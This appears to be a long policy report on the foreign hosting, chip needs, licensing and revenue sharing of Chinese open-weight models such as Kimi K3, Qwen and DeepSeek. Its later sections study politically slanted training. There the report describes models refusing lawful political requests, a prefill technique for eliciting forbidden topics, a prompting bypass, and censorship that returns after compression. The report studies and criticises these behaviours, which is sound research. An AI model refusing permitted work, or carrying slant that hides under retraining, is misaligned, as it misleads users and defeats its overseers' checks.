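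The specialist hosts also carry more than the routers. Fireworks, an American host, said in early November 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on its customers' customised models, which is more than everything that passes through OpenRouter. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expects the company's daily total to be well above 100 trillion, because customised models are only part of its business. Lambert calls the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise" and notes that Amazon and Microsoft, which probably serve much of it, haven't published a breakdown by type of model.

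Fireworks doesn't appear to have said how many of its tokens come from Chinese models. The number is probably large, since developers build most new public derivatives on Qwen. Self-hosted use, such as Airbnb's customised Qwen models, is even harder to measure because it doesn't appear in any router's ranking.

### Who runs the tokens

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the chips that run it, because a router may send a request for DeepSeek to DeepSeek's own service or to another host. OpenRouter's customers can see which host handled a request, but its rankings by model don't show the host.

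Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) fills part of the gap by estimating how many tokens each host on OpenRouter handles. For 26 August 2026, it lists 82 active hosts with a combined total of about 18.4 trillion tokens. The total splits by type of company as follows.

| Type of host, 26 August 2026 | Tokens that day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' services, such as Xiaomi, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 5.6 trillion | 30% |
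| Independent hosts outside China, such as DeepInfra and Together AI | 2.4 trillion | 13% |
| Novita, a host that is hard to assign to one country | 0.6 trillion | 3% |
| "Stealth" services, where developers test unnamed models | 4.0 trillion | 22% |
| Large clouds, and developers outside China serving mostly their own models | 5.8 trillion | 32% |

These totals cover all models, so estimating where the Chinese ones ran requires a second figure. The leading Chinese models handled an average of 8.7 trillion tokens a day in the second week of September. If the Chinese companies' services carried about as much then as in late August, and ran only those models, they handled 64% of that traffic. Other hosts would have handled the remaining 3.1 trillion tokens a day, close to what the independent hosts and Novita carried in total. So around a third of the Chinese-model tokens on OpenRouter probably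 ran on other companies' services. The share for August may be somewhat lower, since use of Chinese models was growing in the two weeks between the dates.

By late November the foreign part seems to have grown. The best evidence concerns DeepSeek's most popular model, V4.1-Flash-1017, which averaged 14.3 trillion tokens a day in the last week of the month. On 27 November DeepSeek's own service handled 6.2 trillion tokens across all models, according to Vantage. Even if all of them were for V4.1-Flash-1017, that is only 43% of the model's daily average, so other hosts must have carried more than half of its traffic, unless that Friday was very unusual. The two largest hosts after DeepSeek and Tencent were DeepInfra and Wafer, which together handled 4.6 trillion tokens.

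The same data gives only rough bounds for all Chinese models together. The leading Chinese models averaged 23.7 trillion tokens a day that week. DeepSeek, Tencent, MiniMax and Baidu, the four Chinese companies among the fifteen largest hosts, handled 12 trillion tokens on 27 November, about half that average.

The foreign share was between 24% and 57%. It would be 24% if the other Chinese services had all just missed the top fifteen, since ten more services, counting Novita, could then have handled 6.1 trillion tokens between them. It would be 57% if every open-weight token on OpenRouter had come from a Chinese model and no other Chinese service had handled any.

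One day of data is weak evidence for either bound. Vantage shows Tencent's share of traffic falling by 34 percentage points in the seven days to 27 November, soon after Tencent launched a new model, while DeepSeek's rose by 13 points. Price also affects which host gets the tokens. OpenRouter used to send requests mostly to the cheapest host, which favoured a developer's own service when it was the cheapest. It recently began to weigh speed and reliability too.

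OpenRouter's traffic may be a poor sample. Fireworks was not among its top fifteen hosts on 27 November, so it handled at most 0.6 trillion tokens through OpenRouter that day. But Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. This large American host therefore does nearly all of its business outside OpenRouter, where Vantage can't measure it, and the same is probably true of Baseten and the big clouds.

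If half of Fireworks' customised tokens come from Chinese models, and OpenRouter's Chinese-model traffic divides evenly between Chinese services and others, hosts outside China would handle 32 trillion of 44 trillion tokens a day, or 73%.

The calculation leaves out foreigners who use a Chinese developer's app or API directly. If they used 20 trillion tokens a day, the share would drop back to half. That much use is quite possible, because it would equal only 4% of the 500 trillion tokens that China uses daily, according to People's Daily.

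DeepSeek-R1's early history suggests that foreign hosts can grow while the developer's own service loses traffic. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that use of R1 and V3 on third-party hosts had risen nearly 20-fold since R1's release in January 2025, while visits to DeepSeek's website had fallen.

The evidence suggests that between about a quarter and about three-quarters of foreign use runs on non-Chinese companies' services. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because the known gaps in the data include several large American hosts. No source gives a total, so any single figure would be a guess.

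Even a complete count by company wouldn't show where the chips are, because Tencent or Alibaba can serve a foreign customer from a data centre in Singapore, perhaps on rented Nvidia chips. The Chinese companies' share is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much foreign use depends on chips inside China. The new American licence requirement for remote access concerns this kind of rented capacity abroad.

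### How many chips the visible traffic needs

The number of tokens can be turned into a rough number of chips. To produce or read one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that it uses for that token:

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's current Flash models are lighter versions and probably use fewer, so 37 billion is a cautious choice for the average. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. For the 166 trillion tokens that the leading Chinese models handled on OpenRouter in the last week of November, the calculation is:

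- 2 × 37 billion × 166 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations a week
- divided by 604,800 seconds = 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- divided by 10¹⁵ = about 20,000 H100s working at full speed
- divided by 0.2 = about 100,000 H100s working at 20% of full speed

Real servers run below full speed because they have to wait for data from memory, and because capacity sized for the busiest hours is partly idle at night. Twenty per cent of full speed is only a plausible average, and the other inputs are also uncertain. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

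| Change to the estimate | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| Traffic of mid-September (61 trillion tokens a week) | 37,000 |
| 15 billion active parameters | 41,000 |
| 104 billion active parameters, as in Kimi K3 | 285,000 |
| Chips at 5% of full speed | 400,000 |
| Four-fifths of tokens reuse saved results | 20,000 |

The last two rows correspond to the two main factors the formula leaves out. One is memory, which limits how fast a chip can generate output. In Umans's demanding test of Kimi K3, each B300 produced about 73 output tokens a second. That takes only 15 trillion operations a second, or 1.5% of what even the older H100 can do. If output made up most of the traffic, the estimate would be several times too low.

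Input made up 99% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in October, and a chip can process a long prompt much more efficiently than it can generate output. Much of the input is also text that the model has already read, because agents on OpenRouter average 112 turns per conversation. Hosts that save earlier results can skip most of the arithmetic for that repeated text. On OpenRouter, fresh input costs customers almost eight times as much as input whose results the host has saved. If hosts reuse saved results for four-fifths of all tokens, the number of H100s needed falls to about 20,000. Assuming 15 billion active parameters as well lowers it to about 8,000.

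Another method, which starts from a measured speed rather than an assumed 20%, gives a similar result. If 1% of the 166 trillion tokens were output, hosts had to produce 2.7 million output tokens a second. At the 73 a second per B300 that Umans measured, this would take about 38,000 B300s. A B300 does a little over twice the arithmetic of an H100, so the total is equal to the computing power of roughly 85,000 H100s. This estimate assumes that every request went to a model as large as K3, which makes the result too high, and that Umans's test had a similar mix of input and output.

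One part of China's chip supply is large enough for a comparison without counting the rest. In November 2026, Beijing was keeping roughly 600,000 H200s out of the mainland. H200s have more memory than H100s but do arithmetic at the same speed, so these count as about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The main estimate of 100,000 is a sixth of that, and the estimate with saved results is about a thirtieth. China's whole supply for the year is larger still because it also includes Chinese-made chips and the H200s that did get through.

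Comparing token counts avoids most of the assumptions about chips. China uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day, and the leading Chinese models handle about 24 trillion a day on OpenRouter, just under 5% as many. Chinese companies' services already seem to carry around half of the 24 trillion. If those services had to take over the rest, China's inference load would rise by only 2% or 3%, assuming that the models used at home and abroad are similar in size.

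Foreign hosting saves China very little computing power at the scale outsiders can observe. The chip controls alone could hardly have prevented this much foreign use, because without foreign hosts China could probably have served these customers from its own stock of chips, if it had chosen to give them priority.

An individual developer is in a much weaker position because it can't draw on the country's whole chip supply. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked eighth on OpenRouter in late November, behind a model that handled 6.6 trillion tokens a week. If Kimi K3.1 Pro uses as many active parameters as K3, its OpenRouter traffic could have needed up to about 11,000 H100s running at 20% of full speed. Several of China's largest internet companies had each received slightly fewer chips than that, about 10,000 H200s. Serving that traffic would be a heavy burden for a start-up that had to stop taking subscribers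 in July.

The hidden traffic could also make the national figures much larger. If Fireworks serves 100 trillion tokens a day and all of them come from Chinese models, total traffic would be about five times what OpenRouter shows. The main estimate would then rise to around 500,000 H100s, close to the total stock in Hong Kong, though reusing saved results could bring it back to about 100,000. Growth alone might raise the estimate by a similar amount. The leading Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold in the eleven weeks to late November. Another 20 weeks at that pace would take the main estimate to 600,000 H100s, unless hosts got more tokens from each chip.

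## What Chinese developers earn and give up

When a host outside China runs a Chinese model, the developer may earn nothing from it. DeepSeek released its V4 models under the standard MIT licence, as Willison notes, so an American host can sell the models' output and keep all the money. The host also keeps the record of what customers asked for and where the model failed. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba began seeking a share of the money by adding conditions to the licences of their largest models.

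### What a developer gains from free weights

Moonshot loses a sale to Fireworks only when the customer would otherwise have paid Moonshot. A developer that is short of chips therefore gives up less than it seems to, because it would have had to turn some of those customers away.

Free weights also advertise the developer's paid services. Programmers who have tried a model on a laptop or through a host know how it behaves, and some will later want the developer's own version. The Qwen team's GitHub page for Qwen3.8 presents Alibaba's chat site, coding tools and API before explaining how to run the model locally.

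Moonshot's sales grew quickly even though anyone could download its models for free. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot might have sold even more if its models had been closed.

Outsiders improve the models too. Engineers at other companies write faster serving code and make compressed versions, and Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. The original developer can study whatever outsiders publish. But neither the MIT licence nor Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires anyone to publish a modified model, so a company can keep its improvements private, as Anysphere did with Composer 2.

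A start-up may benefit most from the attention when it is raising money. In July 2026 Moonshot was finishing a funding round at a valuation of more than $30 billion. By early September its valuation had reached $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Its current sales of $300 million obviously don't explain that valuation. Investors had just seen K3 perform close to the best American models, and anyone could check its performance because the weights were public. It is impossible to say how much of the increase came from the model's quality and how much from its openness.

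### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one extra condition. Companies had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This gave Moonshot publicity but no income, because a host could sell K2 without asking Moonshot for permission or paying it.

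Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, published with the weights a year later, keeps the display clause and adds a requirement for companies with a "Model as a Service" business. These companies give others access to a language model, for example through an API, and let them control its inputs or training. Any such company with revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose.

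The $20 million limit applies to the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from K3. Microsoft would therefore need an agreement before selling any K3 output, and it couldn't avoid this by hosting the model through a small subsidiary. A host as small as Umans may well fall below the limit and owe nothing. The licence doesn't set a price, so a large host would have to negotiate one.

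Several kinds of use need no agreement:

- Routers are exempt if they merely relay requests to models that other companies host, as OpenRouter does.
- Makers of end-user products are exempt if the model works only inside particular features or a particular tool.
- Companies may use K3 internally, as long as outsiders get neither the model nor its output. They don't have to display the name either.
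- Anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners" is exempt from both clauses.

These terms would apply differently to DoorDash and Airbnb, American companies that the House committees investigated. If DoorDash used K3 to review its own code, that would be internal use, and it would owe Moonshot nothing. If Airbnb replaced Qwen with K3 in its customer assistant, the use would not be internal, because guests would see the output. Airbnb would still need no agreement, because the assistant is one feature of a product. But Airbnb's service earns far more than $20 million a month, so it would probably have to show guests the name "Kimi K3" unless it bought access from a certified partner.

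The exemption for certified partners helps Moonshot earn money, because it gives large companies that want to avoid the display rule a reason to choose a host that has a deal with Moonshot. The rule may be hard to enforce, because Moonshot can't inspect the servers of every company that might be using its weights.

### Alibaba's version

For much of 2026, Alibaba kept its best models closed and published only smaller ones. It also began to charge for Qwen Code, its coding tool. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes these changes as a sign that Alibaba wanted revenue from its top models more than it wanted wide use of them.

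On 12 August, two weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open model of that class. A company that sells access to the model, or a work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Internal use is exempt, as are some single-purpose tools. The threshold is higher than Moonshot's, but the clause covers more products, because Moonshot's clause excludes most finished products. A coding assistant like Cursor would probably need Alibaba's permission to build on Qwen3.8-Max, while under the K3 licence it might only have to display a name.

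| Model | Weights published | When a host needs an agreement | When a product must show the model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Never | Over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | Never | Never |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Group revenue over $20 million in any 12 months | Same as Kimi K2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Revenue over $50 million in any 12 months | Same as Kimi K2 |
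| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Never | Never |

Alibaba also held back some features from the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. According to Qwen's description published with the weights, the open version handles only text and always reasons before it answers. Alibaba's paid version also accepts images, can answer without reasoning, and includes built-in tools. Its default context is a million tokens, about four times the open version's default. A foreign host therefore sells a weaker product than Alibaba does, even if it runs the weights perfectly.

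The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has all its features and a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0. eWeek sees the small model as bait for developers, who will inevitably outgrow the free model and pay Alibaba for the large one. Some probably will, but it isn't inevitable, since a company that uses the large model internally never has to pay, and DeepSeek offers large models to everyone else for free.

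### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of what the big American clouds earn from K3. In late August 2026 it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, three people told Reuters, whose report ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. A deal might have been the first large revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud. It would also have created payments that the US government could forbid, at a time when US officials were accusing Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model and obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denied that copying explained K3's performance.

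A few smaller cloud platforms had already signed such agreements with Moonshot, according to Reuters' sources, who did not name the platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed its own revenue-sharing deal in July but not the percentage. Alibaba was seeking similar deals with major users of its new model.

China Money Network still described the talks with the three cloud providers as under way on 3 September. None of the companies appears to have announced a deal by early December. The talks may have failed or be continuing in private.

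At least one of the three clouds, Microsoft's, has offered K3 since July, through Fireworks on its AI model platform, Foundry. Microsoft provides billing, identity checks and governance, and Fireworks runs the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft had offered an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, in Foundry at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. AWS's documentation for Amazon Bedrock, *Moonshot AI*, lists Kimi K2.5 and K2 Thinking but not K3. The new licence seems to have kept K3 out of the clouds' own catalogues, although K3's size or the accusations against Moonshot could also have made them hesitate.

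In August it was still unclear how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. A developer that runs its own service can count them, but once the weights are on Amazon's servers, only Amazon's records show how much customers used. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as revenue. Large cloud customers often negotiate discounts or commit to a total amount of spending across many products, and it isn't obvious how much of such a bill should count as K3 revenue.

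Moonshot isn't in a strong bargaining position in these negotiations. Reuters reported that big cloud providers are the main way for a developer like Moonshot to reach large companies. The providers can sell DeepSeek's models without paying anyone, and they can let Fireworks deal with Moonshot. But K3 was the best open model available in August, and Moonshot can offer things that aren't in the public files, such as technical help and a briefing before the next release.

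### Where $100 of sales goes

Suppose a host sells $100 of K3 output and pays Moonshot the full 30%. Moonshot gets $30 without paying for any of the computing, and the host has to buy or rent the chips out of the remaining $70. If Moonshot had sold the same output itself, it would have received all $100 but paid for the chips.

Which is better for Moonshot depends on how much the chips cost. Moonshot filed for its Hong Kong listing confidentially, so its margins aren't public, but Alibaba's prices give a rough idea. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters for each token, nearly as many as K3's 104 billion. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) puts its overseas price at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for K3. If Alibaba covers its costs at these prices, computing should take up roughly 40% to 70% of what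 customers pay for K3. The true cost is higher if Alibaba is selling at a loss to win customers, which it may be. The table assumes that computing costs $50.

| For each $100 that customers pay | Moonshot sells directly | Host pays Moonshot 30% | Host pays Moonshot nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot receives | $100 | $30 | $0 |
| Host receives | $0 | $70 | $100 |
| Who pays $50 for computing | Moonshot | Host | Host |
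| Left for Moonshot | $50 | $30 | $0 |
| Left for the host | $0 | $20 | $50 |

Moonshot has to pay its staff and train new models out of what is left. On these numbers it earns more from a direct sale than from a host's sale. But many of the host's customers would never have bought from Moonshot, because they want an American supplier or because Moonshot had no capacity for them. Let *d* be the share of the host's sales that Moonshot would otherwise have made itself, and *c* its computing cost per $100. The deal makes Moonshot better off if:

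30 > *d* × (100 − *c*)

With computing costs of $50, Moonshot gains from the host's sales if it would have made fewer than 60% of them itself. With costs of $30, the limit is 43%. If computing costs Moonshot $70 or more, it earns at least as much from the host's sales as from its own, whoever the customers are. This last case is plausible, because American export rules keep the B300 out of China, and Umans got far more tokens for its money from that chip than from the older B200. Where the controls leave Moonshot with less efficient chips, they give it more reason to let an American company serve the customers in return for a share of the sales.

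The MIT licence lets other companies host a model without paying its developer, so the developer loses the profit from every sale it could have made itself. It has to hope that the publicity and outside improvements are worth more than that lost profit.

The actual split can be more complicated. When a customer buys K3 through Foundry, Microsoft sends the bill and Fireworks runs the chips, so three companies may each want part of the $100. The 30% is Moonshot's opening request. If a cloud and Moonshot agreed on 15% instead, Moonshot would earn half as much from each sale, and the cloud in the example would earn $35 instead of $20.

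### Prices

Open weights normally push prices down, because hosts sell the same model and customers can easily switch. On the day Moonshot published K3, OpenRouter listed seven companies offering it, but Willison found that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did.

A revenue share would help to explain this. A host that pays part of its sales to the developer has to charge more to break even:

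break-even price = computing cost ÷ (1 − developer's share)

If a million output tokens cost a host $7 to produce, it breaks even at a price of $7 when it owes the developer nothing, but at $10 when it owes 30% of revenue. Every large host with the same deal faces the same 43% increase, so competition between them can't remove it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Umans also charges $15 for output and has no deal with Moonshot. Demand exceeded supply in those weeks, so a host could fill its chips without cutting its price. The newest servers were also expensive to rent. And a new host doesn't yet know its own costs, so copying the developer's price is a safe way to start. First-day prices are therefore weak evidence of what hosts will eventually charge under competition.

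If K3's price stays high, competition will probably come from other models. Alibaba charges 60% less than Moonshot for output from Qwen3.8-Max, a model of similar size. However, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Qwen3.8-Max produced so many tokens in tests that it cost $1.13 per task, compared with $0.86 for K3. DeepSeek takes no share from companies that host its models. Moonshot can ask for 30% only while customers think K3 is enough better than the free alternatives to justify the difference.

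### Whether hosts can pay for the next model

The traffic on OpenRouter gives a sense of how much a revenue share might bring in. Kimi K3.1 Pro handled no more than 6.6 trillion tokens a week there in late November. Suppose that it has the same prices and terms as K3, that 1% of the tokens are output, and that hosts charge an eighth of the normal rate for the 80% that reuse saved results. The average price of a million tokens is then:

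- output: 0.01 × $15 = $0.15
- new input: 0.19 × $3 = $0.57
- saved input: 0.80 × $0.38 = $0.30
- total: about $1.02

At that price, 6.6 trillion tokens a week bring in about $6.7 million, or $350 million a year. If other companies served all of this traffic and paid Moonshot 30% of the revenue, it would receive about $105 million a year. This is an upper limit on what they would pay for OpenRouter traffic, since Moonshot presumably serves some of it itself and small hosts owe Moonshot nothing.

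The $105 million would be a large addition to Moonshot's $300 million in annual recurring revenue, especially as almost none of it would be spent on chips. If computing takes half of the price, Moonshot would have to sell $210 million directly to have as much left over. But the amount is small compared with what Moonshot is raising from investors, which gives some idea of what it expects to spend. It raised more than $2 billion in May and hopes to raise $3 billion from its stock market listing. Hosts would have to sell $10 billion of Kimi output for Moonshot's 30% share to reach $3 billion.

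Sales outside OpenRouter could be several times larger, and a deal with all three big clouds might increase them further. For now, investors are paying for Moonshot's next model. They value hosting income mainly as evidence that the company can eventually make money from weights it gives away. Without that evidence, Moonshot may find it harder to justify publishing its best models. Alibaba's closed releases earlier in 2026 show that a leading open-weight developer can change course within months.

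### Usage data and feedback

A developer that serves its own model can see which requests fail, when users rephrase a question or give up, and whether code written by the model passes its tests. This information is especially useful for training agents. Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max partly by scoring its attempts at simulated office and programming tasks, some of them several days' worth of work. A company that knows what customers ask agents to do can make such tasks more realistic.

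When someone else serves the model, that knowledge goes to the host or the maker of the product. Anysphere learns from programmers where Composer 2 goes wrong, but Moonshot receives none of this feedback. On Foundry, Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* states that Microsoft and Fireworks share data with each other and that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems. A competitor can even use the feedback to train its own derivative of the developer's model.

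The value of the missing data is hard to estimate. Alibaba says it may use content from its Qwen Chat app, with identifying details removed, to improve its models. But Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing its main sources of usage data, because Alibaba doesn't say which other products contribute. Without fuller disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether user data made a large difference to any Qwen model.

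Chinese developers probably lose less training data to foreign hosts than the volume of foreign traffic suggests. Some hosts keep no customer data, so nobody learns from those requests. Large companies also commonly refuse to let suppliers train on their text, and they would refuse Moonshot too if they used its API. Chinese developers also have an enormous number of users at home, whose requests reveal many of the same mistakes in programming and mathematics.

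Developers can recover part of the rest from public sources. Users report faults on Hugging Face and GitHub, researchers publish test results, and anyone can download the public derivatives and see which changes helped. Moonshot can use its tool for checking hosts to find out whether a bad answer came from the model or from a faulty set-up. Developers also get some data directly from their own foreign customers.

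A contract could give Moonshot more data. Data access was among the unresolved points in its talks with the American clouds, although Reuters' sources didn't say what kind of data. Error rates and totals for each type of task would be useful to Moonshot and reveal little about any one customer. Full conversations would be much more useful for training, but many customers chose an American host to keep their conversations away from a Chinese company. Moonshot is therefore least likely to get feedback on how its models do in the daily work of large foreign companies, such as processing American insurance claims, and its users in China can't easily supply that feedback.

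## What influence China gains when others run its models

Foreign hosts can keep the money and usage data from a Chinese model, but they run weights that a Chinese company trained under Chinese law. Beijing hopes the spread of these models will bring it influence. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. In July, Xi Jinping said China would promote its open models abroad and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries, as Tan reported in *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026).

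Running a Chinese model might expose foreign users to politically slanted answers, make them dependent on the developer's next model, or give them a reason to buy Chinese chips. Beijing might also keep some control over copies already abroad. The evidence for political slant is much stronger than the evidence for the other effects.

### Censorship in the weights and on the server

A Chinese developer can censor a model by training it to avoid or slant certain answers, which changes the weights, or by running a filter on its servers that blocks requests and answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own API, where a filter sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A company that downloads R1 avoids this filter but still gets any censorship DeepSeek trained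 into the weights.

DeepSeek trained a lot of censorship into R1. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that the model censors. It also found that the censorship passed imperfectly to models trained on R1's answers, and that a simple prompting trick bypassed most of it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews research on R1, notes that the censorship persists across languages and doesn't seem to come only from DeepSeek's API.

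In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how often DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, using 190 free-response questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports. The Commerce Department had a stake in the findings, which it presented as proof that American AI dominates, but independent researchers have found the same kind of slant.

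CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with a larger set of questions. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and it showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. The scores from the two tests aren't comparable because the questions differ, but the slant was stronger in Chinese both times. By this measure, an American host with English-speaking customers passes on only a small part of the slant.

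Less is known about the newest models. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and asked the Commerce Secretary whether the centre would test for them again (Khanna, 2026). Earlier results also came out slowly. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings stayed inside the department for months.

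*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Kimi supplied a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities instead, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

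| Models | Request concerns China | Another country | A fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American closed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The four large Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests about another country. They also refused about a quarter of the requests that had nothing to do with China, while the American models refused none of those set in another country. The Chinese models could therefore refuse to help a campaigner in Atlanta because of caution that developers probably adopted with Chinese politics in mind.

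In Chinese, the 62-point gap shrank to about 20 points, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing. Evasive answers made up 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English. CAISI's finding that English is less affected therefore holds for party talking points but not for refusals.

The experiment can't show how much of this a downloaded copy would keep, because Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. The last row of the table gives a rough idea. It covers Qwen and Llama, an American model, which anyone can download, and their average gap was about 15 points. If Llama had no gap, Qwen's would be about 29 points, less than half that of the four large Chinese models. The difference could come from filters on Chinese servers or from stricter training of newer models.

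Stricter training is probably part of the explanation. In *Guided Intelligence*, a study for the China Media Project, Colville, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. They also compared Kimi K2 Thinking's weights, running on Hugging Face's platform, with the chatbot on Kimi's international website. The Hugging Face version was more slanted on several subjects, including religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The website's chatbot could search the internet and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan, it began an answer from international sources and then replaced it with a refusal.

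A foreign host would run that model without Moonshot's filter, but also without the web search that made some answers more balanced, unless it added its own search. These results don't necessarily contradict CAISI's 7% figure for English, because the China Media Project chose subjects on which the party is especially sensitive.

Western and Russian models also censor their answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official UN languages. They found refusals or omissions in every group, mostly aimed at the developer's home audience. If Chinese developers censor mainly to satisfy regulators at home, the effect on foreign readers may be largely a by-product.

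None of these studies measured whether the answers change anyone's mind. Much of the known foreign use also has little to do with politics. DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi in its code-review system, where questions about Taiwan are unlikely to come up. Counts of tokens or derivative models therefore greatly overstate how many people see slanted answers. A chatbot that answers schoolchildren's history questions could matter more than a far larger number of coding agents.

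### How far retraining removes the slant

The American search company Perplexity made the best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship from a model. In 2025 it retrained DeepSeek-R1 and released the result as R1 1776, a reference to American independence. In its own test on a fixed set of questions, Perplexity found no remaining political censorship.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, looked for a model's forbidden topics without having to guess them in advance. They wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and let the model continue. For each topic it listed, they had the model write and answer six requests, and counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time. They used the topics they found to prompt the model for more.

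The full-precision version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters remained uncensored. But when Rager and colleagues compressed it to eight bits per parameter, it again refused to discuss certain topics, in line with the party's views. The retraining had apparently covered up the old behaviour without removing it completely, and rounding the weights was enough to bring some of it back. Hosts routinely compress models to save memory, so test results for the published weights may not hold for the version that customers use. This is only one model, though, and other retraining methods might survive compression better.

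Both 70-billion-parameter models in the study, DeepSeek's and Perplexity's, are variants of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained its variant on R1's answers, and the variant acquired R1's censorship. A model built on a non-Chinese base can therefore acquire Chinese censorship if its training data include a Chinese model's output.

Products built on Chinese models show similar traces. Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it once replied that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The model acknowledged Japanese occupation of the disputed Senkaku Islands when the question used only the Japanese name, but called them ancient Chinese territory when the question also included the Chinese name. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users based on DeepSeek V3,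 gave a balanced answer about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", but gave Beijing's official line when "its" had a misplaced apostrophe.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none free of such guidance. That standard is strict, since a derivative that answered 99 questions fairly and one with party slogans would fail. The researchers asked each question only three times, so they can show that slant often survives adaptation but not how common it is in ordinary use. Developers who adapt a model for legal research or Ugandan languages have little reason to pay to remove the slant, and may not know which questions to test.

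### Huawei, Ethiopia and the next release

The House chairmen compare Chinese models with telecom equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural, bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen expect removing Chinese models to take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

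Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a more careful version of the comparison in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). She points out that nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a back door in Huawei equipment for state espionage. In her account, China's power came from being a supplier that customers couldn't easily leave. State banks lent foreign buyers the money for the equipment. Huawei came to hold many of the patents that 5G networks need, and China gained more say over technical standards.

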